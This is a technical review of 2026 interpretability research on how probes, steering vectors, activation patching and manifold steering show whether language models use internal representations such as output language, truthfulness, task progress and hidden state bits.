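*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often draw causal conclusions from correlational evidence. It uses refusal as an example. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If an edit at that layer changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect under the conditions tested, but this doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

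*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) adds the stricter requirement that, for something to count as a state of the computation, later steps must operate on its edited value. Together, these ideas give four levels of evidence.

| Claim | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe reads the property from activations | Later layers may ignore it |
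| Necessary | Removing the property changes behaviour | The removal may have damaged something else or triggered a fallback |
| Sufficient | Adding the property produces the behaviour | The addition may simply push the model towards one output |
| Used as a state | Later operations give the results that the edited value implies | The model may behave differently with other operations or on other tasks |

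A model's representation of its output language passes several of these tests. In *Steering the Language Axis*, a 2026 study of how models select a language, adding a direction at layer 18 of the small model Qwen 3.5-2B turned English output into text that was 99.4% Chinese characters. A random direction of the same length produced 2.7% Chinese characters. In a separate test, removing the direction at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%, while removing it at early and middle layers did little. The study does not conclude that the direction is strictly necessary for representing Chinese, because the model may fall back on English when something disturbs its choice of language.

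### Readable properties that steering does not change

Other properties are easy to read but seem to give researchers no control. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied the realization effect, in which gamblers tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, one about an open account and one about a closed account. The direction also separated open from closed accounts in held-out prompts.

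They then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly in both directions, by 12 francs at a strength of −50 and 7 francs at +50. Before steering, wagers were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's reading along the direction. This difference fell to 5 francs when they controlled for features of the prompt such as its subject and the amount of money involved.

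This is good evidence that the direction doesn't control wagers. It is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the distinction at all, because Walsh and Barkett steered at only one layer and one token position. The models' unsteered choices also didn't clearly follow the human pattern, so there may have been no realization effect for the direction to control.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied a process state, namely how far a robot has got with its task. Their model, π0.5, chooses a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. A probe on the model's first layer predicted the remaining share of the task with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But when they changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple, the probe's prediction hardly changed, even though the robot was making no progress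 on the new task. They call a property weakly decodable if a probe works on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the probe also responds correctly to such changes. A second probe, trained with altered instructions, passed the stricter test but had an R² of only 0.33.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then shifted the first-layer activations by the equivalent of 20% of the task. Probes at later layers did not detect the shift, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. However, the steering direction came from a type of first-layer probe whose output had not depended on the instruction, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the model uses a better representation of progress elsewhere. The probe was still useful for raising an alarm when progress stalled, which requires no steering.

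A failed steering experiment can mislead in other ways. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, reports that steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested, while activation patching had a clear effect at particular layers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that identified whether statements were true with perfect accuracy, although small amounts of steering had no consistent effect. The unsteered model gave no truthful answers in the condition tested, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

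### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

Steering along a probe's direction is an imperfect test of whether the model uses what the probe reads, because the direction also reflects how to cancel noise. Suppose the first number in an activation is a concept plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. Two examples with the concept have activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two without it have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for both examples with the concept and −1 for both without it, so the best probe is (1, −1). The difference in means is (2, 0). Used as a probe, it scores the example with the concept higher in only three of the four possible pairs of one example with the concept and one without, for an AUROC of 0.75.

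Suppose later layers respond only to the first number. A push of length 1 along the difference in means moves that number by 1. A push of the same length along the probe's direction moves it by only about 0.71, because part of the push changes the noise instead.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions that runs from a noise-cancelling probe to the difference in means, Δμ:

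w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. The formula corrects strongly for that variation when λ is small, and w points along Δμ when λ is very large. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose strengths at which each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

At the main layer studied, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. However, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the difference in means, while for sentiment it worked about as well. Steering along a probe can therefore have a weak effect because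 of the choice of vector, even when the model uses the concept.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a single probe to separate information the model uses from information that only the probe uses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Their set had 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe detected whether a factual statement was true while the model was instructed to answer deceptively, with an AUROC of 0.98.

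They ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. The two top-200 lists shared only 22, though chance would give about two. They then subtracted different groups of features from the activations.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
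|---|---|
| 16 random features | 1% |
| 16 features that ranked high only for the probe | 6% |
| 16 features that ranked high on both lists | 13% |
| 54 features that ranked high on both lists | 27% |

The features that ranked high only for the probe affected the probe's reading much more than they affected the answers. They resemble unit b in the small network above. But removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18% of answers. A single probe can mix features that the model uses with others that it doesn't, so asking whether "the probe's direction" is causal may be too coarse.

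Tiwari and colleagues also show that controlling a model's answer is different from controlling whether that answer is correct. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affected the model's tendency to answer "True", and removing them did not make it more honest. The study covers only one model, and mainly one layer and one task, so the proportions may not carry over to other probes.

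### Which directions later layers respond to

Even a well-chosen vector can work in one sentence and fail in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the effect of steering into three factors. They represent a concept by a list r with a 1 for every token that expresses it and a 0 for every other token. Let p be the model's current probabilities for the next token, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in an activation into changes in the token scores. For a small push v, the change in the concept's total probability is approximately

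SD(Jv) × SD(r) × correlation(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations (SD) and the correlation give each token a weight equal to its probability in p.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the output responds to a push along v, regardless of how the output changes. Shafran and Geva found that only a few directions had much capacity at any one point in a text, and that these directions varied with the text. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the effective number of such directions was about 23 to 47, roughly 1% of the available dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear-probe directions, which is further evidence that a good probe can point partly along directions that hardly affect later layers.

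The second factor, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens. This is 0.5 when q is 0.5, but about 0.01 when q is 0.0001. In the experiments, steering mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already plausible. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the top 2.5% of tokens.

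The third factor, alignment, measures whether a push favours the concept's tokens over others. Shafran and Geva steered with a direction for green on the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and measured the effect on the next word. The last token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green", seven positions earlier, had an effect 3.2 times larger than steering at the last token.

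In a larger test with 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the same vector suppress its own concept. An average over many prompts is therefore hard to interpret, since the same vector may have a strong effect in some contexts and no effect, or the opposite effect, in others.

Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only the high-capacity directions. These probes had typical steering scores 17% to 118% higher than those of ordinary probes, depending on the model, while their accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. This restriction might help with process states too, but the method measures a concept by the words that express it. No fixed set of words expresses whether a long solution is correct, so an equivalent test for correctness would need a different measure.

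### Different vectors with the same effect

When steering does work, it doesn't reveal exactly which direction the model uses. In the two-unit network, adding (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −5) changes the output by the same amount. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the same argument for larger models. For small pushes, the change in the token scores is approximately αJv. If n is a vector for which Jn = 0, then

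J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. Any multiple of n works as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. Someone who observes only the output can't tell which one corresponds to the model's own representation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two models and five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text for each trait. The scores differed by an average of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the usual threshold for a small effect. They also compared vectors they had extracted in two ways. In one case the two pointed in nearly opposite directions, yet the text they produced scored almost the same for sentiment.

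The mathematical point is sound, but the experiments support it less well. The random vectors were not inert. For formality in the Qwen model, adding the steering vector moved the token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random vector on top moved them by a further 40.9, although the trait scores stayed much the same. Similar trait scores could also mean that two vectors were equally weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert directions from how much activations naturally varied along them, not from J itself. A direction along which activations rarely vary could still affect the output.

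The amount of ambiguity also depends on how many prompts a researcher tests. J changes from prompt to prompt, and Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions change with it. A vector that has no effect in one context may have one in another, so testing varied prompts should rule out some of the alternatives, though not a direction that every later computation ignores.

### Editing a running state

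The most demanding test is whether the model computes with an edited value. Shih and colleagues built a task in which they could predict exactly what should happen if it did. The model follows a series of moves among eight states, each consisting of one of four positions and a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, but the bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of the bit. The task had two versions with different rules for the bit, called Q8 and D8 after the mathematical groups that define them.

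Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move. They then edited its layer-12 activation at the token showing the current bit. They took the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, projected it onto the span of 16 directions, and added the result to the activation. The edit changed the internal value but not the written text. If the text showed a 1, for example, the edit set the internal value to 0.

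Suppose the text implies that a bit is 1, an edit changes the model's stored value to 0, and the next move flips the bit. A model that computes from the text should then give 0, while one that computes from the edited value should give 1. The model's next bit matched the result expected from the edited value in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions outside the chosen set, produced a match in only about 2% of cases.

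This result alone could mean that the edit merely pushed the model towards writing a 1. The move-swap control tests this by keeping the edit the same and changing the next move. If the new move leaves the bit alone, a model that uses the edited value of 0 should write 0, whereas a push towards 1 would produce a 1 after either move. The model's answer changed with the move. The share of answers that fitted the actual move exceeded the share that fitted the alternative by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

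Another control used an activation from a real run in which the bit had the desired value but a different result came next. If the edit had carried over that run's answer, the model should have repeated it. Instead, it followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8. Shih and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% of answers matching the edited value.

These tests relied on correct written states up to the edit. When Qwen generated the earlier states itself, and the researchers kept only the runs it had got right so far, the match was 90% in D8 and 66% in Q8, below the 70% threshold they had set in advance. The final answer still followed the edited state in 72% of these cases in Q8 and 85% in D8.

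The value took up very little of the model's activation space. One direction was enough to change it in Q8, and two were enough in D8. In D8, the direction along which the activations varied most did not change the value on its own, so a researcher who tried only that direction would have missed a value that the model demonstrably used.

This is the clearest evidence here that an activation edit can change what a model computes from, but the hidden bit is an intermediate value. It isn't a stored fact, because it belongs to one series of moves, and it isn't a quality signal, because it doesn't indicate whether the computation is going well. The model had also learned to write the bit out. Shih and colleagues also tested the original model and one trained on the same moves with only the final answers. A probe could read the bit perfectly in all three models, since it was a token in the text,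 but the edit worked only in the model trained on the intermediate states, and results in the other two were at chance.

The same test would be harder to run on a quality signal, because researchers usually don't know what should follow from it. They would first have to establish, for example, that the model checks its work when its confidence falls below some level. Lowering its confidence below that level should then make the model check its work if it can, or respond in some other appropriate way if it can't.

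In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer a more general method that doesn't require the researcher to label the state in advance. They let a hidden state form, choose what the model has to do next, and compare states by the responses that follow. Two states can give the same answer now but lead to different results later. In a blind test on 16 models with known structures, the method identified the right type of structure in 14.

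### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues also studied function vectors, a common steering method that can make a model perform a task without valid examples in the prompt. To build one for translation into Spanish, a researcher gives the model prompts with worked examples, finds the attention heads that contribute most to the correct answer, and averages their outputs. Adding this vector can make the model translate even when the prompt's examples pair English words with the wrong Spanish ones.

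The vector may work by recreating the state that good examples would have produced. If so, copying the activation from a prompt with correct examples should also work, and the vector should work when its size is roughly the natural difference between that activation and the one it replaces. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions, using translation into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B and conversion of verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B. They expressed each effect as a share of the effect of copying the correct activations at every layer from the edit onwards.

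| Edit at the last token of the prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Neither prediction held. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Size alone did not explain the effect, since four other vectors of equal length in Llama did little or pushed the model away from the right answer. In Qwen, however, a function vector for a different task produced 67% of the reference effect, slightly more than the intended one.

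An edit of this size could bias later layers towards certain outputs or activate pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. Shih and colleagues found no sign that the model quickly turned the vector into a lasting state of its own. When they added the vector and then subtracted it a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared.

A function vector could also have a similar effect to directly editing the hidden bit. In Q8, it produced the desired next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The two edits look similar if judged only by the next answer, but at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions that the direct edit used, which Shih and colleagues had shown to hold the bit.

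The failure of the one-layer patch supports a limited conclusion because the patch replaced the activation only at the last token. Earlier tokens still carried information from the incorrect examples, and later attention heads could copy it forward. The correct task state may also be spread over several positions or form at a later layer. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer for each model because steering worked well there, so function vectors may behave differently in other tasks or layers.

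## Why do some edits make a model's output incoherent?

A steering vector for positive sentiment should turn a neutral restaurant review into praise. If a researcher adds too much of it, the output may become incoherent. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", which is arguably positive in tone but is no longer a review.

The usual explanation is that the edit has pushed the activation off the activation manifold, the small part of the available space that a layer's activations occupy on ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues define the manifold as a low-dimensional set that activations stay close to, with high probability, on inputs the model handles reliably. Training shaped how later layers process activations near this set but did not determine how they process others, so an off-manifold edit can produce gibberish,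 no change, or exactly the answer the researcher wanted.

### How an edit leaves the manifold

The simplest cause is too large a step. Xu and colleagues measured its effects by giving each prompt two suitable replies, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite. They defined preference as the log ratio of the two replies' probabilities. They defined utility as the log-odds that the model produces either reply, so it falls when the model stops giving a proper reply of any kind.

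As the strength m of an edit increased, preference rose linearly at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction. Steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning of a single weight matrix all showed this pattern, so the loss of coherence is not limited to activation edits.

Xu and colleagues explain both curves with a validity factor D, which shrinks as the edited activation moves away from the manifold:

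D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)⁻ᵖ

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

Here m₀ is the strength at which the edited activation lies on the manifold, and L and p control how fast validity decays. Utility has the same formula as preference, without the term αm. If m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.2 at m = 4. With α = 1 and β = b = 0, preference at those strengths is 0.8, 1 and 0.8. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 therefore weakens the intended effect and damages the text.

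The formulas fitted most of the measured curves with an R² above 0.95. This supports a smooth decay better than it supports the manifold explanation, because the formulas have several adjustable parameters and use only the strength of the edit, not a measured distance from the manifold. Large steps also do not always make the output incoherent. The function vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 26 and 77 times the natural size.

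A moderate step can also leave the manifold if it goes in a straight line where the manifold curves. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages lay in weekday order around a loop.

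If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, neighbouring days would be 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart, and Monday and Thursday would be about 154.3° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday would be cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, while the point halfway round the arc, between Tuesday and Wednesday, would be at the full distance of 1. The straight-line midpoint would be 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.97 from both Monday and Thursday, so it wouldn't be close to any day. An edit that moves along this line can therefore go in the right direction between two valid points and still produce an invalid one if it stops halfway.

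Combining parts of two valid activations can have the same result. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a class of inputs whose activations fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two activations on the edge of the disc:

source = c + (r, 0), target = c + (0, r)

A coordinate patch takes the first number from the source and the second from the target:

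patched = c + (r, r)

distance from c = √(r² + r²) = √2 r ≈ 1.41r

The patched activation lies outside the disc even though both original activations belong to the class. More generally, if the source differs from the centre by u and the target by v, the patch leaves the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². Grant and colleagues extend the argument to every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Some patches stay on the manifold, but a researcher who tries enough pairs will eventually produce one that leaves it.

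They also found that three common methods produce activations that diverge from the natural distribution: mean-difference patching, reconstruction with sparse autoencoders, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions that produce the desired answers when patched. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other.

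Copying a whole activation avoids mixing coordinates, but it can put a normal activation at the wrong token. The vector from a comma in one sentence may be unlike anything the model produces at a verb in another. The other positions also keep their original activations, which later attention heads combine with the copied one. Grant and colleagues' definition covers this mismatch because it compares an edited activation only with natural activations of the class it is meant to represent. Patching between a correct and an incorrect solution carries the same risk, since the two texts may not line up step by step.

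### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An edit can leave the manifold without changing the model's behaviour. Like the inert vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath described, it may lie along a direction that doesn't affect the next operation, so the result doesn't change. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless. Divergence is also harmless when later layers use only a number's sign. Changing the number from 3 to 5 may create a combination that no input produces, but the model behaves as it did before.

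Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive in that context. The output may then be just what the researcher expected, for a reason that has nothing to do with how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns an activation (a, b, c, d) to class A if the sum of three units is above zero:

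unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the two class-B activations gives the last two rows of the table.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
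| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes both answers to A, a 100% success rate. But the first change comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural input. The second goes through unit 1, as one of the natural A activations does. The average of the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a sum of 0 and would not count as A, so the mean of a class isn't necessarily a member of it.

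A hidden pathway can also cause errors later, when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. After the edit, the first B activation gave the expected answer, A, when the context number was below 0.75, but gave C when it was higher. Natural inputs give C only when the number is above 1. A test that used only context numbers below 0.75 would have missed this side effect.

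Whether divergence is pernicious depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Both successes in the table show that an edit can make the network answer A, but the first is misleading as evidence that the network normally reaches A by moving along this direction.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a similar problem in patches that replace only one direction of an activation. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

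h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but nothing downstream depends on it. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is zero for every input. The third carries the signal. A patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 does not change the third unit, yet it fully controls the output. For example, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and adds half of it to the dormant unit.

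Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary". They patched from sentences with the names in the other order to try to make it answer "John". The MLP at layer 8 was a good place to look for an illusion because earlier work had found that it contributed little to this task. Its hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected.

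| What they patched at layer 8 | Fall in the lead of "Mary" over "John" | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that "John" scored higher on average. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of each direction, the residual-stream direction lost little of its effect, so they regard it as a genuine representation of the order of the names. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, so they regard it as an illusion.

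"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" also shows that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, the kind ROME makes. An edit could therefore insert a new fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the old fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost useless for choosing the layer to edit.

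Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, dispute the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations nearly always vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so a good representation may have a disconnected part. To illustrate this, they applied the test to the third unit in the three-unit network, the one that carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the same patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion under this test.

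This counterexample depends on the length of the direction. The standard patching formula assumes a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues state that this would make the loss larger. The hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so the three-unit network doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' test either. They acknowledge that the roles of the network's units are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the genuine direction with the illusory one.

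Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are harder to dismiss. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that one name's lead over another can shrink by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, and that three components with this much influence would together be enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall, but trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply force one answer and might not work for other facts.

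The two groups' measurements agree. In their own runs, Wu and colleagues found that a direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers and one in the MLP about 4%. The MLP direction remains suspicious because replacing the whole activation did nothing useful, while replacing only that direction had a sizeable effect. A part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest normally cancels it or if the patch creates a combination that doesn't normally occur. Comparing the two patches is an easy check, but it doesn't show how often researchers are misled in practice.

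### Planted pathways

It is hard to measure how often edits succeed for the wrong reason because nobody knows all the pathways in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding pathways of their own. Their benchmark uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and two simple tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

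Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input of a later MLP, but only above a threshold, which Liu and Chen set higher than the value reached on any benchmark prompt. The units therefore stay silent unless an edit pushes the model into an unusual state. There are four types of pathway, which differ in how the planted units influence the answer:

- silent pathways use new units that write directly to the residual stream;
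- hijack pathways drive one existing neuron;
- distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons;
- in-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons, but never push any of them outside its normal range.

After each successful edit, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million edits this way.

On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Two standard distance measures, one based on the nearest natural activation and one on the local shape of the manifold, detected these edits with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. On the other task, the AUROCs never exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often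 needs a larger edit. Distance also fails to separate harmless from pernicious divergence. In a smaller synthetic network, measures set to catch 90% of pernicious cases also flagged 93–100% of harmless ones.

Their alternative looks at what happens after the edit. Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) reruns the edited model while holding later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the decision disappears:

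HPC = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

The margin is the chosen answer's lead over the other answer, and HPC is zero if clamping increases this margin. Suppose the typical margin is 4 and an edit makes "she" lead by 3. If "he" leads by 2 after clamping, HPC is (3 + 2)/4 = 1.25, which means the decision depended heavily on abnormal activity.

Among successful edits, HPC detected those that had used silent, hijack or distributed pathways with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. These scores are high partly because all three types push individual units outside their normal range, which is what HPC checks for. In-range pathways are a better test, and on them HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also moves later activations towards combinations seen in natural runs reached 0.73 to 0.85 in both Pythia models and on one of the two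 tasks in Qwen, but 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task, where no detector was reliable.

Methods that search for an effective edit were especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were of the three detectable types, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. Penalizing abnormal activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5% in GPT-2 small, though it also lowered the success rate somewhat. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, most of its remaining successes on this task used planted pathways, even with the penalty.

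The results are more reassuring in models without planted pathways. For ordinary patching, mean-difference edits and DAS, no more than 0.8% of successes in any model and task had an HPC above 1. The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. With one main direction excluded, 49 of its 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task had an HPC above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All 59 involved edits at the last token of the prompt. These successes are only candidates, since clamping can also disturb later layers in ways that exaggerate the effect.

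The low rate applies only to the kind of abnormality that HPC can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the three detectable types but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the final position. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that standard edits seldom drive single neurons out of range on short, two-answer tasks. It doesn't establish that these edits use the model's normal mechanism, and it didn't include edits during long reasoning.

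### Steering along the curve

If some edits make the output incoherent because they move activations in a straight line across a curved manifold, following the curve should help. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with a method called manifold steering. They averaged the activations for each value of a concept, such as each day of the week, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points on the curve, and compared this with moving along a straight line between the same two endpoints.

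Steering along the weekday curve moved probability through the days in order. Steering along the straight line made it jump between days that were not neighbours, an effect called teleportation. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer of the correct type.

They also fitted a curve to the model's natural output probabilities and checked whether distances between activations correlated with distances between outputs. The first two columns of the table give these correlations for unedited runs. The last two give the total departure from natural outputs during steering, where lower is better.

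| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line | Departure with manifold steering | Departure with linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, manifold steering stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues then started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The search used the same reduced space as the original fit, which may have made agreement easier, but it was not set up to follow the curve.

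The weekday experiments show that incoherence after an edit is not evidence that the target is causally irrelevant. The activations at this layer clearly controlled which day the model gave, since moving them along the curve changed the day in an orderly way. A researcher who had moved them only along the straight line might have seen garbled outputs at the midpoint and concluded that the model didn't use the representation.

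Curvature can also make an edit change something other than its target. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution's mean and spread. They then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Moving the activations halfway along a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 shifted the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve largely avoided this.

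A wider spread normally means that the model is less certain, so the straight-line edit accidentally altered an uncertainty-like state. The wider spread may still be natural, since the model's predictions also widened for a while when the numbers in a list really did switch from a mean of 300 to one of 700, then narrowed again after about 300 tokens. Anyone who edits confidence, or measures it after another edit, has to allow for such side effects.

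Manifold steering requires the researcher to know which values a concept can take and how they are arranged. This is easy for weekdays but would be harder for the correctness of a long solution, which has no agreed sequence of intermediate values.

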